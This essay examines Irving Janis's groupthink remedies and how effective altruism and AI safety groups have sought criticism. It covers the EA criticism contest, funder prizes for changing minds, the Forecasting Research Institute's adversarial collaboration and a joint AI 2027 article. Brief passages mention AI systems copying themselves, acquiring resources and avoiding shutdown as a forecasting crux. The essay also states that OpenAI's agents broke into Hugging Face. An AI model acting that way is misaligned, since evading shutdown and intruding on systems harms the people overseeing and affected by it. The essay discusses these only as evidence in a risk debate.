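Janis ended his 1971 essay with nine recommendations for bringing out a group's disagreements before it acts, many of them based on the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. People in effective altruism and AI safety have worried about the faults Janis described but have mostly tried other remedies. They have paid critics to find their mistakes and arranged long, structured arguments with skeptics.

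### Janis's nine remedies

Janis explained the purpose of only some of his remedies, but the purpose of the others is fairly clear from the symptoms and decision defects he described.

1. The leader asks every member to act as a critic, and accepts criticism of his own judgment. This counters self-censorship and pressure on dissenters.
2. Leaders who give a group a question do not state their own preference at the start, so that the group examines a wide range of options.
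3. The organization has several outside groups, each with its own leader, work on the same question. This keeps the main group from becoming insulated.
4. Before the group settles on a plan, each member discusses it with trusted colleagues in his own department and reports their reactions. Rusk kept such reactions from Kennedy's advisers.
5. Outside experts attend meetings in turn and challenge the core members, who might otherwise talk one another out of taking warnings seriously.
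6. At every meeting that compares options, at least one member plays devil's advocate and argues against the majority as a good lawyer would. This makes it harder to ignore unwelcome facts.
7. If a rival is involved, the group spends a long session on the rival's warning signals and writes alternative scenarios of its intentions. This guards against stereotypes.
8. The group sometimes splits into subgroups under different chairmen, which then meet to work out their differences. A false sense of unanimity is less likely to survive this.
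9. After reaching a preliminary decision, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting, at which members express their remaining doubts as vividly as they can and rethink the whole issue. Groups with groupthink rarely reconsider their first choice.

Janis admitted that these remedies have drawbacks. Open criticism can prolong a debate when a crisis needs a quick answer, and it can leave people feeling rejected, depressed or angry. A leader who invites doubts and then detests the conclusion may end up in a power struggle with the group. Consulting outside groups makes leaks more likely. Janis also observed that executives usually change their procedures only after a serious error has hurt their pride.

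Janis's two examples of successful decisions are thin evidence for his nine remedies. Later research on leadership gives the most support to the second, that leaders should not state their preferences at the outset. Psychologists have also tested the devil's advocate directly, with disappointing results.

### The devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared people who pretend to disagree with people who really do. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that supposedly came from other people but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of these people shared her preference for a low payment. In some sessions, another argued for a high payment, either out of conviction or because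 the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a devil's advocate had mostly found more support for their original view, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter had thought more widely. In a second experiment, published in 2001, a sincere minority led people to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who believed the position he had agreed to argue.

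Nemeth told the interviewer in Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending. She thinks people rethink an issue because they discover that someone truly believes something different, and that the information itself matters less.

German psychologists found a similar but milder pattern. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really preferred different options searched for information less one-sidedly than groups that used a devil's advocate. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that a devil's advocate reduces this bias, but less than real disagreement does. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found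 that groups were less inclined to keep investing in a losing option if their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. The technique therefore seems to help a group use the disagreement it already has.

Nemeth knows of one good substitute for dissenters when a group has none. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, after the partners choose a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then has to defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth called this "a clone of authentic dissent".

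### The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest

In *Announcing a contest* (2022), Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad offered $100,000 for the best criticism of effective altruism, and possibly another $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment". They thought people wrote too little good criticism because it was often thankless, and feared that the movement would become too deferential as it grew. They also hoped to correct the habit of underestimating how uncertain other people are, which is very close to Janis's illusion of unanimity.

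The organizers welcomed outsiders and anonymous entries. They also encouraged "red teaming", which means looking for the strongest reasonable case against something "whatever you actually think about it". Nemeth's evidence suggests that this kind of role-playing is less likely to change minds than an essay by a real opponent.

The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund. The ten original judges included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, two employees and a board member of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Rebecca Kagan, who later left the board of Effective Ventures over its handling of FTX. At least two judges read every entry, and none could veto a winner. The judges promised to stand aside if they had a conflict of interest.

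The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Nobody received the extra $100,000. Alex Bates won $25,000 for two analyses of the charity evaluator GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations. Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for an essay on population ethics. Jennifer Lin won the same amount for reviewing the "biological anchors" report, an influential forecast of when advanced AI will arrive that compares the computation it might need with that of brains and evolution. Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for an essay on nuclear scientists who wrongly believed they were in an arms race, in which he warned that well-meaning people in AI could make the same mistake.

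At least one entry had a measurable effect. Three researchers argued that GiveWell had not properly accounted for how the benefits of deworming children fade over time. A GiveWell employee agreed that the change would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. GiveWell uses explicit models, so a critic can find an error in one and calculate its effect on grants. Forecasts of catastrophe from AI cannot be checked against comparable data, so it is much harder for a critic to win the argument.

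The contest did not help the movement address its most urgent problem, its dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried. One judge later listed the essay warning about crypto donors among the notable entries that did not win a prize. The judge had hesitated to include it but thought it raised an important risk. When the organizers announced the results, shortly before FTX collapsed, a reader asked why nobody had looked into the ethics of Bankman-Fried's fortune.

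The rules may have contributed to this failure. The organizers cautioned entrants against criticizing particular people's actions or motives, especially without asking them first, and suggested taking private complaints to the community health team. The rules were a sensible way to prevent personal attacks, but the movement most needed criticism of one person's conduct.

### Two complaints about comfortable criticism

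Before the judges had chosen any winners, Mowshowitz (2022), in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, argued that the organizers wanted only criticism that did not challenge the movement's basic beliefs. He listed 21 of these beliefs, from utilitarianism to the duty to win converts, and strongly disagreed with most of them. He thought critics would conclude from the contest's wording and criteria that fundamental objections were unwelcome, though he did not think the organizers intended this.

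Mowshowitz's best example was the preference for "constructive" entries that recommended a specific, realistic action. A person who has found a serious problem may not know how to solve it, and will stay silent if others expect a solution. He also objected that all the judges were insiders. He accepted that insiders are the right people to judge whether an essay has changed insiders' minds, but only if they judge it on that alone. The organizers said they wanted to do this, but added seven other virtues to look for.

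Scott Alexander made nearly the opposite complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, arguing that effective altruists enjoyed sweeping criticism. A careful post by one of the movement's leaders typically got 25 to 50 upvotes on its forum, while an attack on its approach to development aid got 389. He thought people happily agree that their field is too individualist or rests on the wrong paradigm because this doesn't accuse anyone of a particular mistake. He compared them with psychiatrists, who readily admit that their profession is systemically racist but get offended if someone asks why they prescribe one form of ketamine and not another.

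His example from the movement was Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's $200 million criminal justice reform program, which argued that the program had done less good than the funder's other grants. Identifiable people stood to lose status, and respondents politely questioned both the review's arithmetic and its fairness. The review won $5,000 in the contest.

The evidence partly supports both complaints. The anonymous "Doing EA Better" describes resistance to criticism of basic methods, which Mowshowitz would expect, and to criticism of prominent people, which Alexander would expect. The neglected warnings about Bankman-Fried support Alexander more, since they were specific complaints about someone many people wanted to believe in. Mowshowitz's prediction that the judges would avoid fundamental criticism was less accurate. They rewarded Gloor's challenge to a common way of thinking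 about future people and several essays on how devoting one's life to maximizing good can cause harm.

The judges also gave $1,000 to Mowshowitz's attack on the contest, although many of them disagreed with it. One judge, who was neither a consequentialist nor an insider on politics, largely agreed with him but came away more optimistic about such contests. The judge who wrote *What I learned from the criticism contest* had read 170 entries and offered a different defense, arguing that fundamental criticism rarely changes readers' minds right away but makes them notice a problem the next time it comes up, and that after about three years they have become different people. This may be true, but it is hard to test and would excuse almost any result. The same judge was bothered by an apparent "information cascade" in AI risk circles, in which people adopt a belief because others already hold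 it.

A contest's prizes may also be too small to overcome the fear of criticizing a funder. In 2022 the average entry earned about $350. A researcher who thinks there is a 1% chance that her essay will cost her a $100,000 grant has an expected loss of $1,000. The contest would therefore attract only researchers who don't share this fear, write unusually well or enter anonymously.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

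In September 2022 the Future Fund offered $15,000 to $1.5 million to people who could change its views on AI. Its managers published their probabilities, including a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control of AI if AGI was built by 2070. They promised large prizes to anyone who moved an estimate past a stated threshold, and they planned to have expert forecasters look for deserving entries they had missed. This met two of Mowshowitz's objections, since the managers defined in advance what would count as changing their minds and did not rely only on insiders. But FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and the managers resigned.

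Open Philanthropy (2022) had praised the Future Fund's openness to criticism, and it later took over the idea of a contest. Open Philanthropy (2023) called its own AI Worldviews Contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's and offered $225,000, hoping that people who had already begun essays would share them. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges disagreed widely, with answers from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second.

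The contest drew 135 entries, and six won between $25,000 and $50,000 each. Most of the winners were less worried about AI than the judges. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates should be high if investors expect AGI soon, because people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. Rates were not high, so either investors were wrong or AGI was not near. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal and did not understand why the essay won. Another commenter thought it was obvious without interest rates that investors weren't expecting AGI. The speed of AI progress since then suggests that investors' failure to expect AGI in 2023 was poor evidence about whether it was near.

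Bates, who had won the largest prize in 2022, won again with an essay that combined many people's estimates of AI risk. He used the geometric mean of odds, which gives much less weight to high estimates than an ordinary average does. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds (1 to 99 and 1 to 1) is about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Critics said that Bates should have reported the ordinary average, 9.7%, instead of his much lower headline figure. Others replied that the geometric mean works well for combining forecasts, and thought his real mistake was to treat the steps toward catastrophe as independent.

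In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and sometimes rewarded clear arguments for conclusions they rejected. When readers asked whether the contest had changed the funder's mind, Schukraft answered that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He did not name any grant that Open Philanthropy had changed as a result.

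The complaint that judges reward only criticism they like therefore doesn't fit the 2023 contest well. The judges paid people to disagree with them, then kept roughly the same opinions. They may have been right to keep them, given how fast AI has advanced. But Open Philanthropy did not say which arguments had persuaded anyone, and Mowshowitz expected this omission to waste most of the entrants' and judges' effort. One worried reader thought the choice of winners made the funder look less concerned about AI than it was.

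Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions. It described the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament as the best recent challenge to its own views on AI, and disclosed that it had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the Institute in December 2022, after the tournament ended. Paying for research that contradicts one's own views runs counter to several of Janis's symptoms, though critics should ideally not depend on the funder they are challenging.

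### The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did not close the gap, and the Institute wanted to know why.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people with opposing views agree beforehand on the questions and on what evidence would count. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists Philip Tetlock, who had tested Janis's theory decades earlier, among its seven authors. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters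 and two specialists.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
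|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the discussion. The team found little sign that misunderstanding caused the disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Those summaries are further evidence that at least some people in AI safety do not stereotype skeptics, although the participants had volunteered for weeks of discussion and were probably more open-minded than most.

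The team asked participants for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates, and looked especially for ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger. The concerned participants said they would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such ability. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the definition was unclear, since restarting copies on ordinary servers is much less impressive than breaking into secure computing clusters.

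Even this question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 0.1%. The researcher sees a 50% chance of a dangerous demonstration by 2030, and would change her estimate of catastrophe to 24% if it happened and 16% if it did not. The skeptic sees only a 10% chance of a demonstration, which would raise her estimate tenfold, to 1%. Without one, her estimate would fall to almost zero.

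If the demonstration happens, the gap between their estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to 23, even though the skeptic has changed her mind a great deal by her own standards. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 16. Each also expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own. Given the researcher's odds that the demonstration will happen, the skeptic's estimate should rise to 0.5% on average. Given the skeptic's odds, the researcher's should fall to 16.8%. Two honest people can therefore agree on a test and still both expect it to support their own view.

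Evidence that resolved one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Economic growth and progress on ordinary AI abilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

Their views of the longer term were surprisingly close. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform human experts at almost all mental tasks by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the skeptics. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years, for example by greatly reducing the population or people's well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result. But the median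 concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

The remaining disagreements were about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from the many large animals that died out after people arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and nobody found a decisive reason to abandon either one in eight weeks of conversation. The rapid progress since 2023 supports the concerned group on timing but is much weaker evidence on the other three disagreements.

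*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), a journal article, has a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". A new round with the same participants would be a good test of whether they do what they said they would. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which is closer to a real demonstration of danger than anything the skeptics had seen in 2023.

### A joint article by rivals

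In November 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* on what they agreed about. Both teams thought that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require more transparency and learn to track what AI companies were doing. They also thought it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to accelerate its own research out of control.

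The article did not resolve the main dispute, about how soon strong AGI would come. It did show that the two teams wanted many of the same policies anyway, which the Forecasting Research Institute's study could not show because its questions were mainly about probabilities. The article is also a good answer to people who treat the two camps as enemies. But a joint article, like an open letter, selects for agreement, and neither team had to change its mind to sign it.

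### What nobody has tried

Few of these efforts match Janis's remedies closely.

| Janis's remedy | Closest attempt | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every member a critic | Criticism and Red Teaming Contest | Most entrants were not making the decisions they criticized |
| Impartial leaders | None | Funders published their estimates before inviting criticism |
| Several outside groups | 2022 forecasting tournament | Participants estimated risks and did not plan what to do |
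| Consulting one's own colleagues | None on the public record | |
| Outside experts | Outside evaluators at Anthropic | They examine safety, not the decision to build frontier AI |
| Devil's advocate | Red-team essays | The writers had no part in the meetings |
| Studying rivals | Adversarial collaboration and joint article | The rivals were intellectual opponents, not competing labs or states |
| Separate subgroups | Concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 | They did not have to reach a decision together |
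| Second-chance meeting | None on the public record | |

The funders had a good reason to break Janis's second rule by publishing their probabilities. Critics need to know a funder's probability before they can try to change it, and a published threshold makes it harder for the judges to shift the standard later. But applicants who know the funder's opinion may write what it wants to hear. A funder could avoid this by asking its staff and some outsiders for their estimates separately, and announcing its own only after collecting them.

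Nearly all the efforts dealt with general beliefs, such as the probability of catastrophe, while Janis's remedies apply to a particular decision that a group is about to make. Somebody can win a prize for showing that a forecast is weak without affecting the next grant. The most serious omission is therefore the second-chance meeting. Before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, participants in such a meeting could have asked what would happen if the grant sped up a dangerous technology. In early 2022, the Future Fund's managers could have asked what they would do if their donor turned out to be dishonest.

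Such a meeting would cost $20,000 if ten people spent two days on it and their time was worth $125 an hour. For a $30 million grant, it would pay for itself if it had at least a 1 in 1,500 chance of preventing a complete waste of the money. It would be more worthwhile still if the grant might also do harm.

A lab could do the same before it trains a much more powerful model or rewrites its safety policy. Nemeth's findings suggest asking people who already oppose the plan to make the case against it, and using a written memo like Finchwood Capital's only if nobody opposes it. Some companies may already hold such meetings privately. They could publish the objections and their own answers after the decision, with dangerous details removed, as the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy published their probabilities.

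Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to these remedies. If the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman had held a larger meeting, he might have heard of their plan and stopped it. The four of them could still have held a second-chance meeting among themselves and asked what they would do if the staff and Microsoft sided with Altman.
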